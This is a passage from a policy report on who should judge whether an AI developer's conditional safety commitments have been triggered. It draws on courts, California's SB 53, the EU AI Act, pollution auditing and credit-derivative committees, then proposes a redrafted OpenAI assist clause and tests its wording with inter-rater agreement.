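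Courts are slow. Musk's dispute with OpenAI took about two years to get from his first complaint to a trial. OpenAI's example of a triggering condition is a better-than-even chance that a rival will build AGI within two years, so that period might be over by the time a court ruled that the condition had been met. A judge can issue an emergency order sooner. Musk asked for one in November 2024 to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company, and the judge refused it about three months later.

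Courts can compel people to hand over documents and answer questions under oath, which no invited assessor can do. At the trial, Kolter had to testify that OpenAI's safety committee had twice asked for a delay, which is how the public learned of the requests.

A drafter can avoid much of the delay by having an expert decide and leaving a court only to enforce the decision. Companies often do this when selling a business, by appointing an accountant to settle the final price. Courts usually accept the accountant's answer unless there was fraud, bad faith or, in some contracts, an obvious error. If an expert panel decided whether a developer had built AGI, a judge could check that the panel had answered the question in the contract without needing to know what AGI is.

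### California's Senate Bill 53

Legislators can give a public authority the right to sue, even where no customer or rival could. California's Senate Bill 53 has done this since January 2026. It applies mainly to developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. The law leaves capability thresholds to the developers. Each must publish a safety framework that explains how it defines and assesses its thresholds, and must comply with that framework. The state's attorney general can ask a court for a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

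Suppose Halden's framework contains its rule of two break-ins in twenty attempts. The tester records three, and Halden sells the model anyway without the promised safeguards. The attorney general can sue, and a judge can decide the case from the test record and the sales date. If the framework instead reads "if we determine that the model is dangerous", Halden can reply that it determined no such thing. The attorney general would then have to rely on the law's separate ban on materially false or misleading statements about a company's compliance with its framework. That ban exempts statements made in good faith, but only if they were also reasonable in the circumstances.

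The developer still chooses the threshold, the tests and the safeguards. It can also weaken its framework if it publishes the changed version and a justification within 30 days. A penalty for breaking a promise gives companies some reason to promise less, and OpenAI's narrower second framework may be an example. The law probably doesn't cover the assist clause, since that promise is in OpenAI's Charter rather than in a safety framework.

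Developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models. The office doesn't approve models. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex has not yet shown how closely the state will examine how a developer interprets its own trigger.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act combines a numerical trigger with an outside adjudicator, the European Commission. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition, or of learning that it will. It may argue that its model is an exception, but it bears the burden of proof, and the duties for systemic-risk models apply unless the Commission accepts the argument. The amount of computation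 used in training is a crude proxy for danger, but the Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

Once the duties apply, the developer must assess and reduce serious risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a voluntary code of practice that gives one way to comply. Signatories define levels of risk, at least partly by what a model can do, and state when a risk is acceptable. They send the Commission's AI Office their framework and a report on each new model, and they must normally also use independent outside evaluators. Officials can then compare a developer's conduct with its own threshold.

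The Commission has had enforcement powers over these models since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, and if those aren't enough, it can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. A separate scientific panel can alert it to a dangerous model. When an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can require safeguards. It can also restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, that is $1.5 billion, which equals California's maximum penalty for 1,500 violations.

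Under the Act, if a developer offers to take certain measures while discussing a serious risk with the Commission, the Commission can make that offer legally binding. A conditional commitment made this way would have a public adjudicator from the start.

Even so, the developer makes most of the early decisions. It chooses its risk levels and tests, and it doesn't need the Commission's permission before releasing a model. The Commission can object later, but by then customers may have been using the model for months. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. It is hard to say how far this exclusion covers a model that a company uses only internally, and the answer matters for any threshold concerned with automated AI research.

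A public body without the power to compel disclosure can only request it. *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026) is a December 4 letter to Anthropic from the chair of a House of Commons committee. Anthropic had declined to give the committee METR's unredacted report because, it said, public disclosure could help other developers. Byrne asked for a confidential copy by December 11, and pointed out that Anthropic could share the material with a committee that examines the risks without making it public.

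### Choosing among the four

| | Expertise | Speed | Access | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel named in a contract | High, if the parties choose well | Weeks, if the contract sets a deadline | Whatever the contract grants | Depends on who appoints and pays the members |
| Embedded assessors | High | Weeks to months | Deep, but the developer sets the limits | No stake in the answer, but they need the developer's cooperation |
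| Courts | Low; they rely on expert witnesses | Months to years | Can compel documents and testimony | Very high |
| Public authorities | Mixed; they can hire experts | Probably months | A legal right to some evidence | High towards the developer, less so towards politicians |

Embedded assessors have the best mix of knowledge and speed, but they depend on the company's goodwill for access. Several companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but they also approved which non-public information METR could disclose. Courts don't depend on a company's goodwill, but they would struggle to rule on a model before its successor replaced it.

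For a capability threshold, a sensible arrangement is for assessors to gather the evidence, a small panel to rule on it within thirty days, and a court or regulator to enforce the ruling. This costs more than relying on METR alone, but it means that the assessors, who need the company's cooperation, don't make the decision.

The assist clause is harder to judge because its adjudicator needs secret evidence about OpenAI's rivals as well as OpenAI. The European Commission can demand information from any developer that offers its models in the EU, but only to enforce the AI Act. METR now has agreements with both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it may soon be better placed than any other outsider to compare the two. But it can't publish either company's secrets, and neither company has asked it to say which is closer to AGI.

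## Choosing, paying and informing an outside judge

An outside assessor can have no stake in the answer and still work on terms the developer sets. Other fields have relied on outside judges for much longer than AI has, and their experience helps show which terms matter.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, whom each factory chose and paid. Auditors had to requalify every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that would have cost about 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

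Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested different terms with the state regulator over two years. They randomly picked about half of the 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions and required each to use a randomly assigned auditor. Every auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and usually a small profit. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings were closest to the engineers' got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

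Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked factories under the old system, without warning their auditors. Those auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For dust and soot, they reported 93% of factories as compliant, while the back-checks found 59% over the limit. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings for this pollutant were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings.

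Under the new terms, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Firms that audited factories under both systems at the same time also reported more truthfully under the new one, so more honest auditors joining the scheme can't fully explain the improvement.

Factories audited under the new terms also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of factories under the old terms, and the dirtiest factories had made the largest cuts. These cuts probably depended on the regulator, which punished offenders and kept its harshest penalties for factories far over the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity at about one factory in ten.

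Because the researchers tested the changes as a package, they couldn't measure how much each one contributed. But there is good reason to think the changes depend on one another. With back-checks alone, an auditor still gains from a reputation for leniency, because factories choose whom to hire. With random assignment alone, an auditor on a low fee still can't afford to measure anything. And an auditor who gets a higher fee without checks can keep the extra money.

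### How traders decide that a borrower has defaulted

A credit default swap works like insurance on a loan. The buyer pays a regular premium, and the seller pays out if the borrower suffers a "credit event", such as bankruptcy or a missed payment. Many contracts can depend on the same borrower, so since 2009 regional Determinations Committees have decided for the market whether a credit event has occurred.

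According to DC Administration Services' *DC Secretary Announces Annual Determinations Committees Outcome*, four of the five committees have had eleven voting members since April 29, 2026. Seven are large banks that deal in these swaps worldwide, one is a regional dealer, and three are investment firms. Dealers qualify largely by how much they trade. The *Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees Rules* (2023) from ISDA, the derivatives industry's trade association, set out the procedure.

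1. Someone in the market submits a question with public evidence. At least one voting member must agree within two business days to take it up, or two members if the question is anonymous. Clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers, can insist on a hearing for borrowers they cover.
2. The committee's secretary words the question neutrally, using a standard form where possible. The first meeting usually follows within a few days.
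3. Members vote by the end of the second business day after that meeting, unless they agree to extend the deadline. They may rely only on evidence that is public or that the committee can publish. The secretary publishes each member's vote by name.
4. A decision on whether a credit event has occurred requires a supermajority. ISDA (2012) put this at 80%, which was then 12 of 15 members. With eleven members, 80% means nine.
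5. If no answer gets a supermajority, three outside reviewers decide by majority. They receive written arguments within seven business days of the referral and rule within five more. They must pick one of the competing answers without changing it, and their choice binds the committee.

The reviewers are senior lawyers, judges or people with at least ten years' relevant experience. Nobody who has worked for a committee member in the three years before nomination can join the pool. If the committee can't agree unanimously on three names, the secretary draws the rest at random from those the committee hasn't excluded.

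A dispute over the Portuguese bank Novo Banco shows why the last step is necessary. In December 2015, Portugal's central bank moved about €2 billion of bonds out of Novo Banco and into the failed bank it had been created from. The committee had to decide whether this was a government intervention that triggered a payout. GlobalCapital's *ISDA overhaul is grounds for dancing in the street* reports that members couldn't reach a supermajority, so under the rules the question had to go to outside reviewers. Without that step, the deadlock would have had the same effect as a "no" vote, and the sellers would have kept their money.

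A judge who rules that a trigger hasn't been met can also rule later that it has. On March 1, 2012, a committee unanimously found that Greece's debt restructuring had not yet caused a credit event. Eight days later, after Greece had forced reluctant bondholders to take part, the committee unanimously found that it had.

The members have conflicts of interest because they trade the swaps they rule on. A member may abstain if it is itself the borrower, but it doesn't have to, and a bank that would gain millions from a payout can vote as usual. The system relies mainly on members' opposing interests and a high voting threshold, which ISDA described as a safeguard against either buyers or sellers of protection. For instance, the eight dealers can't reach the required nine votes without at least one investment firm.

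The industry has decided this is not enough. Since July 2025 a separate Governance Committee has had authority over the rules, and ISDA (2025) proposed that it have no part in individual decisions. But the law firm Ashurst lists at least nine of the eleven voting firms as members of that committee too. In June 2026, ISDA (2026) announced that S&P Global would administer the committees and that the agreed changes included moving towards a decision-making body whose members don't take part in the market. A March 2026 draft, Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *Proposed Amendments to the ISDA Credit Derivatives Determinations Committee Rules* (2026), would also have committees hear more questions automatically and normally explain the main reasons for their rulings.

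### The Credit Suisse write-off

On March 19, 2023, the Swiss authorities announced that UBS would take over its failing rival Credit Suisse. As part of the rescue, the financial regulator, FINMA, ordered Credit Suisse to write off AT1 bonds with a face value of about 16.5 billion Swiss francs. Such bonds pay high interest, but the bank can cancel them if a "viability event" defined in the contract occurs. The bondholders got nothing, while shareholders, who normally lose their money first, received UBS shares worth about 3 billion francs.

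FINMA was one of the authorities arranging the rescue, so it had a reason to find that the trigger had been met, even though it did not profit from the decision. The government also amended an emergency ordinance the same day to authorise the write-off.

About 3,000 bondholders appealed. The Federal Administrative Court's *Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments* (2025) summarises its October 1, 2025 ruling that no viability event had occurred. Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements, and the state's help had provided cash rather than capital. The court also found no adequate legal basis for the order and revoked it. The contract had its own definition of a viability event, which the court read as being about capital. FINMA's position was not absurd, since a bank that can't survive without emergency cash is hardly viable in the everyday sense. The court also rejected FINMA's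 argument, reported by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), that its order was a political act that no court could review.

The ruling came two and a half years after the write-off and has so far provided little remedy. The court hasn't decided whether to restore the bonds, and it has suspended the other cases. FINMA's appeal was still pending on October 22, 2026, according to Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026). The Supreme Court had just overruled that court in a case about Credit Suisse bonuses, finding that the lower court had read the law too narrowly, so the bondholders may still lose.

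Even if Credit Suisse's AT1 bondholders win in court, it is unclear who would pay them. Clancy and Wilkes (2025), in *UBS and the legal labyrinth of Credit Suisse’s AT1 debt*, report that UBS could owe billions or nothing. An investor quoted in Insurance Journal's *Credit Suisse Bondholders Given Fresh Hope by Swiss Court Ruling* (2025) thought neither UBS nor Swiss taxpayers would pay.

Late review can settle what a phrase means for future cases and move money between parties who still exist, but it can't make Credit Suisse an independent bank again. With a safety promise, the harm that review can't reverse comes mostly from wrongly finding that the trigger hasn't been met. If a judge makes that mistake about Halden's model and criminals use it to sabotage a hospital, a successful appeal can't undo the damage. If the judge wrongly finds that the model meets the trigger, a successful appeal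 lets Halden start selling it, though the company has lost some months of revenue and perhaps its lead.

A finding that the trigger has been met should stay in force during an appeal. A critic should also be able to appeal a finding that it has not been met before the launch goes ahead. Both appeals need to take weeks rather than years. The swap committees' reviewers can decide within twelve business days partly because they consider only evidence available when the committee voted. If new evidence emerges, the question goes back to the committee.

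### Terms of appointment

The table turns these cases into eight terms that a drafter can put in the promise or in the judge's contract.

| Term | What to write | What it prevents | How its absence shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Someone other than the developer draws the judge by lot from a qualified pool | Shopping for a lenient judge | The developer keeps rehiring whoever gave it a good answer |
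| Fee | A flat fee from a shared fund, high enough to pay for the tests | Judges who need to please the developer or can't afford to do the work | The fee is lower than the cost of testing |
| Removal | A fixed term, with dismissal only for misconduct | Punishment for an unwelcome ruling | Judges leave soon after ruling against the developer |
| Question | One yes-or-no question that includes the required probability | Answers that nobody can act on | Both sides claim that the report supports them |
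| Access | The judge chooses what to test, sometimes without notice | Evidence prepared for the occasion | Results cluster just below the threshold |
| Deadline | A fixed number of days from an event that outsiders can verify, plus a default | Winning by delay | The launch comes before the ruling |
| Publication | The answer, each vote, the reasons and a list of what is secret | Rulings that nobody can compare or criticise | The public hears only the developer's summary |
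| Appeal | One quick appeal on the same evidence | Mistakes that last for years | The ruling arrives when it no longer matters |

The contract should also protect the judge from being sued over an honest mistake. A judge who might owe Halden a year's lost sales would hesitate to find that the trigger had been met. The swap committees' rules exempt members from damages except for gross negligence, fraud or wilful misconduct.

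### How well the terms would work for AI

The exact question is the easiest term to carry over. If Halden's promise already includes a probability, the question can use the same one. A judge who is unsure whether the model can break in can then still answer yes or no.

Random selection is harder for AI because it needs enough qualified judges. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while only a few groups can test the most advanced AI models thoroughly. Suppose there are five such groups, and two are lenient. If Halden chooses, it can get a lenient judge every time. A random draw gives it one 40% of the time, and a randomly drawn panel of three has a lenient majority 30% of the time. But if three of the five have to step aside because of ties to Halden, too few are left to fill the panel.

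A strict rule on ties would therefore exclude much of the available expertise. Swap reviewers can be judges or senior barristers with no background in finance, and an AI panel could include people whose main skill is weighing evidence. Experts with ties to the developer could answer the panel's questions without voting. This should work well for deciding whether a model broke into a test network twice, but less well for deciding whether AI has doubled the pace of research, because the panel might end up choosing which expert to believe.

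A shared fund is possible, but the Gujarat experiment is weaker evidence for it than it looks, because the researchers raised the money themselves and didn't test a fund that depended on the factories. A fund for AI judges would probably get most of its money from a few large developers, any of which could threaten to leave. Legally required contributions would be safer than voluntary ones.

Back-checks work best when a judge makes many decisions. If checkers repeat a fifth of an auditor's readings at random, an auditor who files ten false readings has an 89% chance of having at least one checked. An AI judge might make only three rulings a year, and if all three were false, there would be a 51% chance that none was checked. A drafter should therefore have a second team repeat some of the tests for every ruling. For Halden's practice network, that team could run another twenty attempts without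 seeing the first results. Any bonus for accuracy would have to allow for the two counts differing somewhat by chance. No instrument measures whether Anthropic's threshold for automated research has been reached, as a meter measures pollution, so a second team could check only the calculations and reasoning.

The largest difference between the swap committees and a judge of AI capabilities is secrecy. The committees vote only on evidence they can publish, but a judge who followed that rule would miss much of the best evidence. The judge needs to see secret material, and outsiders then need some reason to trust the ruling. One option is for a second reader, whom the judge didn't choose, to examine the same material and state publicly whether the judge's published reasons describe it fairly. Developers will resist this because the second reader could leak the material, but that risk is much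 smaller than the risk of publishing it.

The swap committees also benefit from having people with money at stake on both sides, and swap reviewers hear from an advocate for each answer. In a dispute over AI safety, the developer has a large and immediate interest in the answer, while the public's interest is spread over millions of people, few of whom will follow the dispute. A drafter could use the shared fund to pay someone to argue that the trigger has been met.

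Drafters of AI commitments should not copy the supermajority rule. If a panel of five needs four votes to find that a trigger has been met, two members who favour the developer can block every finding. Under a simple majority, it would take three. An odd number of judges also avoids ties.

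## A redraft of the assist clause, and a test of its wording

OpenAI's 2018 promise to assist a rival has many undefined conditions and no adjudicator. The version below fills those gaps. It illustrates how the parts of a commitment fit together and isn't a recommendation to OpenAI or any other company. The forecasting group Merrow and the testing body Calder are invented.

1. A qualifying project is a company with all its subsidiaries, or a government programme. In the past twelve months it must have had a published safety framework and let an outside evaluator test its most capable internal model. It must also agree to give the panel in term 4 any evidence the panel asks for. It does not qualify if the panel finds it more likely than not that the project broke its own framework in that time and has not put the breach right.
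2. On March 1 and September 1 each year, Merrow asks fifteen forecasters with no ties to an AI developer: "If nobody acts on this promise, what is the chance that this developer will have a system within 24 months that beats experienced professionals on more than half of the Calder tasks?" These are 500 pieces of work that people are paid to do at a computer, sampled in proportion to wages. The trigger is met if the median answer for a qualifying project is at least 50%, and at least 10 percentage points above the median for OpenAI.
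3. The trigger is also met if Calder finds that a qualifying project's best system already beats professionals on at least 40% of the tasks, and that OpenAI's best system scores at least 10 percentage points lower.
4. A panel of three decides by majority whether the trigger is met. The attorneys general of California and Delaware approve a pool of fifteen people who have had no financial ties to an AI developer for three years, and draw three by lot for each case.
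5. The panel rules, with published reasons, within 30 days of the day Merrow or Calder announces a result that would satisfy term 2 or 3.
6. If the panel misses that deadline, the trigger counts as met until the panel rules.
7. Within 14 days of the trigger being met, OpenAI offers the project twenty of its safety researchers for six months, along with its unpublished safety research. For 90 days it starts no training run larger than its largest so far. By the end of the 90 days it publishes a plan for further help, or its reasons for offering none.

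### Reasons and alternatives

Prediction markets, where people bet on events, give some evidence about which gaps in wording lead to disputes. For *Can AI Fix Bad Rules?*, Andy Hall and Elliot Paschal had an AI model grade the rules of 10,000 such bets for ten kinds of flaw, then used the grades to predict which bets would end in a dispute. Given one disputed bet and one undisputed one, their method picked the disputed one about three times in four. The strongest warning signs were a vague core question, doubt about which entity counts, and no named source for the answer. The 2018 clause has all three. Hall and Paschal add that some events may be both hard to call and hard to write rules for. AGI is probably one of them, so there is a limit to how much better wording can help.

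Term 1 replaces "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" with a record that somebody can check. The main alternative, judging the quality of the rival's safety work, is closer to what matters but much harder. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores developers' frameworks only on whether they describe the required processes, not on whether those processes are good, and its scorers still found the line between "partially" and "moderately" addressed blurry. Term 1 doesn't measure quality either, so a rival could easily meet it by keeping to a lax framework. This matters less because the first step is small, and lending safety researchers to a careless lab is unlikely to make it more dangerous.

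Term 2 follows the forecasting platform Metaculus's principle that everyone should understand "beforehand and afterward" which outcomes count. One ambiguous word can spoil a question. Traders staked about $57 million on whether the rapper Cardi B would "perform" at the 2026 Super Bowl. Mondaq's *It's Not on the House* recounts that she then appeared briefly in the background of the halftime show without a microphone. "More than half of the Calder tasks" is easier to check than "AGI". The main alternative is to ask which developer will reach that threshold first, but in a race between four equal labs, none would have close to a 50% chance of being first. Requiring a 10-point lead keeps some of the meaning of "before we do" without requiring the rival to be the likely winner.

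The backstop in term 3 is there in case forecasters are slow to notice a breakthrough. The main alternative, the panel's own judgment, would catch more cases but be less predictable.

For term 4, the draft has the attorneys general approve the pool and the pool's members make the decision. This combines two options from before the 2025 restructuring, when Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose* proposed that either the attorneys general or an independent commission of AI experts should enforce OpenAI's mission. OpenAI's own Safety and Security Committee is the obvious alternative and knows the company well, but a rival would be foolish to give its secrets to OpenAI's directors.

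The 30 days in term 5 start from an announcement, so OpenAI can't delay them. Ninety days would allow a more careful ruling but would use up half the time between forecasts. Term 6 makes "met" the default because the first step is small and mostly reversible. If "met" required dissolving the company, "not met" would be the more sensible default.

Term 7 requires far less than the main alternative, the 2018 clause, which at face value requires OpenAI to stop competing altogether. The 2018 clause has a serious drawback, because a panel would demand something close to proof before answering "yes" if it knew that answer would end OpenAI's AGI work. OpenAI can also take the steps in term 7 without agreeing with a rival to stop competing, which reduces the antitrust risk but doesn't remove it. Term 7's weakness is that OpenAI could complete its 90 days, publish its reasons for offering nothing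 more, and go back to racing.

### Four scenarios

| Scenario | Median for each rival | Median for OpenAI | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rival clearly ahead | 70% | 45% | Met |
| Three rivals level, with OpenAI close behind | 60% | 58% | Not met |
| One rival ahead, with a disputed safety record | 65% | 50% | Depends on the panel |
| One rival ahead, but forecasters disagree widely | 51% | 35% | Met, barely |

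When one rival is clearly ahead, the panel does little more than check the rival's framework, its outside test and any alleged breach. Under the 2018 wording, OpenAI could still have disputed the rival's values.

With three rivals level and OpenAI close behind, the draft's trigger is clearly not met. That is arguably the wrong result, since OpenAI said it feared a close race. A promise to assist one rival is poorly suited to this situation, and a pause that all four labs joined would be better. If OpenAI fell back to 45%, all three rivals would meet the trigger. The draft leaves unclear whether OpenAI would then have to provide twenty researchers or sixty, and helping all three rivals equally would barely change the race.

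In the third scenario, an evaluator reports that the rival used a model internally before it had the safeguards its framework required. The rival replies that the safeguards were only for models it sold. The panel has to choose between two readings of the rival's framework, and the draft gives no rule for choosing. A sentence telling the panel to prefer the stricter reading would help. The draft also doesn't make clear whether the rival would have "put the breach right" by adding the safeguards two months later. One panel member might say yes, while another might want proof that the model did no harm in the meantime. The draft does ensure that someone other than OpenAI has to decide.

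For the last scenario, suppose that seven forecasters put the rival's chance between 5% and 20%, seven put it between 80% and 95%, and one says 51%. The median is 51%, so the trigger is met. If that forecaster had said 49%, it would not be. A median usually stops one forecaster from having much influence, but not when the others are evenly split between high and low estimates. Requiring two results in a row would make the trigger steadier but use up six months of a two-year warning. Another fix is to send the question to the panel whenever the middle five forecasts are more than 30 points apart, but this brings back some of the discretion that the numerical threshold was meant to remove.

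### Two readers, twenty cases

Drafters are poor judges of their own clarity. In *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation*, Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson gave people insurance disputes of a kind that had divided courts. The readers disagreed too, but each tended to overestimate how many others shared their reading, and judges made the same mistake. Experience may not help much, since in *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers* (2024), senior lawyers looking for problems in contracts were slightly less consistent with one another than junior lawyers were (0.72 versus 0.77, where 1 is perfect consistency).

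A drafter can test the wording before adopting it by asking two people who had no part in the drafting to decide separately whether the trigger is met in each of 20 invented cases. One case might read: "The forecast is 55% for the rival and 46% for OpenAI. An outside evaluator tested the rival's best model eleven months ago." The trigger is not met under the redraft, because the rival's lead is only 9 points, but under the 2018 clause a reader could decide either way.

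The results below are also invented.

| | Old wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Both readers say met | 5 | 7 |
| Both say not met | 8 | 11 |
| Only the first says met | 4 | 1 |
| Only the second says met | 3 | 1 |

With the old wording the readers agree on 13 cases out of 20, or 65%. That sounds respectable, but two people answering at random would often agree as well. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

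κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which they agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance.

The first reader says "met" in 9 of the 20 cases and the second in 8. If their answers were unrelated, both would say "met" with probability 9/20 × 8/20 = 0.18, and both would say "not met" with probability 11/20 × 12/20 = 0.33. So *p*ₑ is 0.51, and

κ = (0.65 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.29.

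With the new wording they agree on 18 cases, or 90%. Each says "met" 8 times, so *p*ₑ is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52, and

κ = (0.90 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.79.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *LAMUS* (2026), a study of legal arguments, reproduces the usual scale, on which 0.29 is "fair" and 0.79 is "substantial". It also gives 0.70 as a common minimum for studies in which people label legal text. Lawyers don't always reach that minimum. In *Providing More Efficient Access To Government Records* (2020), two attorneys judged whether a legal privilege protected each of 447 paragraphs from disclosure, and their kappa was 0.67.

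With only twenty cases, the scores are rough estimates. Their approximate 95% ranges overlap, at −0.14 to 0.71 for the old wording and 0.52 to 1 for the new, even though the scores themselves look far apart.

Kappa also misleads when nearly all the cases have the same answer. Suppose both readers say "not met" in 18 of 20 cases, and each says "met" in a different one of the other two. They agree 90% of the time, but kappa is about −0.05. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports that two people rating the form of legal summaries gave identical scores 78.6% of the time, with a kappa of −0.11, because they rated almost everything 4 or 5. The drafter should therefore write cases that divide roughly evenly between "met" and "not met", including many borderline ones.

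### Getting more from the test

Readers' preferences affect their answers, but the wording of the question can reduce that effect. *Policy Preferences and Legal Interpretation* (2022) found that people had trouble separating what a statute meant from what they wanted it to mean, but that asking how an ordinary reader would understand it helped. In experiments with 300 laypeople and 339 legal practitioners, reported in *Reducing Sympathy Bias*, Katz found that sympathy for one side swayed participants less when they were told to follow the plain meaning of the law rather than what the legislature intended. The two readers should get instructions like these, particularly if they have strong views about OpenAI.

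The disagreements are often more useful than the score. Of the two attorneys' 75 disagreements, 69 split the same way, and many concerned "talking points" prepared for officials, on which the law was unsettled. Agreeing on how to treat those documents would have removed many of the disagreements. For *AGB-DE* (2024), two experts judged whether clauses in German consumer contracts were legally void, and at first agreed on 76% of them. Much of the disagreement came from vague words in the law, such as "unreasonably long", so they wrote agreed interpretations into their instructions before continuing. But disagreement alone doesn't establish ambiguity, as Garner warns, because one reader may have missed a line.

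If the drafter revises the clause to fix those disagreements and then retests it on the same cases, the score will almost certainly rise. It is better to write 40 cases, use 20 to find problems, and keep the other 20 to compare the old wording with the new.

More readers make the test more reliable, and they needn't cost much. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, had 30 people apply each of 20 university speech policies to 20 cases. Each person judged two policies for $6, and half finished within 18 minutes. At that rate, 30 people could apply both versions of the assist clause to 20 cases for $180. If a share *x* of the readers say "met" in a case, the disagreement score is 4*x*(1 − *x*), which runs from 0 when everyone agrees to 1 when they split evenly. With 24 of the 30 saying "met", it is 0.64. The researchers average the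 scores over the cases, so two texts' scores are comparable only if readers apply both texts to the same cases.

Dong and colleagues also asked each question twice, first whether the policy permits something and then whether it prohibits it. A reader who answers "no" to both has probably found a gap in the text. In *Interpreting Contracts via Surveys and Experiments*, Ben-Shahar and Strahilevitz (2017) propose that courts settle contract disputes by surveying the public and adopting the majority's reading. Their surveys can also show which alternative wording would have made the intended meaning clear.

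AI models are cheaper still, but doubtful substitutes for human readers. When Dong and colleagues used AI to simulate a varied panel of readers, its ranking of the policies correlated moderately (0.48) with the human ranking. Asking a model directly to rate each policy's ambiguity worked much worse. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes a model that was asked whether installing a trampoline counts as "landscaping", a question from a real insurance case. The model answered confidently each time, but whether it said yes or no depended on the prompt. AI is better used to invent hard cases. Dong and colleagues had a model take two policies and write cases that complied with one and broke the other, and a drafter could do the same with the old and new clauses.

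### Agreement on the wrong thing

Agreement shows that readers take the same meaning from the text, but that meaning may differ from what the drafter meant. For example, a clause that applied whenever a rival's name began with A would get a kappa of 1, whatever its drafter had meant.

Real revisions can go wrong less obviously. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) used AI to reword five vague rules for chatbots and tested the results on 5,000 conversations. An AI model judged the conversations using twelve different methods of legal interpretation, and disagreement fell nearly to zero for all five rules. But the rewording changed one rule from requiring that answers "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery to requiring that they "not promote or condone" either. A soup recipe arguably fails the first version but plainly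 satisfies the second. Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning.

A drafter can guard against this by writing down the right answer to each case before anyone else reads the clause. If both readers say "not met" in a case where the drafter thinks OpenAI plainly ought to help, the wording is clear but still needs changing. In the redraft, the close race between four labs may be such a case.

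### Whether precision invites gaming

Because the redraft sets an exact threshold, OpenAI could avoid its duty by keeping the rival's lead just below 10 points. A few confident remarks about its next model might raise its own forecast enough to do this, even if it built nothing. This is probably the weakest point in the draft. Merrow could reduce the problem by giving its forecasters Calder's latest test results for both companies, so that they rely less on publicity.

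But the vague clause is even easier to evade, and evading it leaves no evidence. To game a number, OpenAI would have to influence a forecaster or a tester, and other people may notice. The backstop makes gaming harder still, because OpenAI would have to distort two measures from two organisations.

### Whether any developer would sign

The record so far supports the sceptics. *Will the listed AI companies/labs have merge and assist clauses* (jleibowich and will_aldred, 2023) asked Metaculus forecasters which of three labs would have such a clause on January 1, 2025. OpenAI did, but Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not. *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause* (AABoyles, 2020) asked whether any major AI company would promise by 2025 to give away part of a huge profit, and none did. OpenAI's clause may also have survived partly because it is so unlikely to apply. On a related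 Metaculus question, 27 forecasters put the chance that OpenAI would trigger it before 2031 at 12%. A clearer clause would be more likely to apply, so a lab would give up more by signing it.

The theoretical model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) is more encouraging. It shows that firms racing to build powerful AI gain from joining the profit-sharing pledge in a wide range of scenarios. The firms joined more often when the race was more dangerous, and they rarely wanted to leave after learning how capable their rivals were. But real companies haven't behaved like the modelled firms, and giving away a windfall is easier than slowing down for a competitor.

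A developer has more reason to sign if its rivals sign the same terms, because it might end up receiving the help. In November 2026 OpenAI wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. It called this "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). A company that means this should be able to lend out twenty researchers for six months. The 90-day limit on training runs is harder to ask for, and a drafter could shorten it if getting signatures required a concession.

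Negotiators may not need vague wording to reach agreement. In online public consultations in Taiwan and Austria, Dong and colleagues found that ambiguous proposals won no more support across opposing groups than clear ones. In a separate British experiment, vaguer statements mostly made people who agreed with them less enthusiastic. Company lawyers may well behave differently from members of the public, because they will be held to the exact words.

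A developer unwilling to adopt the whole draft could still adopt term 2 and publish Merrow's figures twice a year. It would keep the final decision, but it would have to explain its reasons whenever it decided that the condition was not yet met and the figures showed otherwise.
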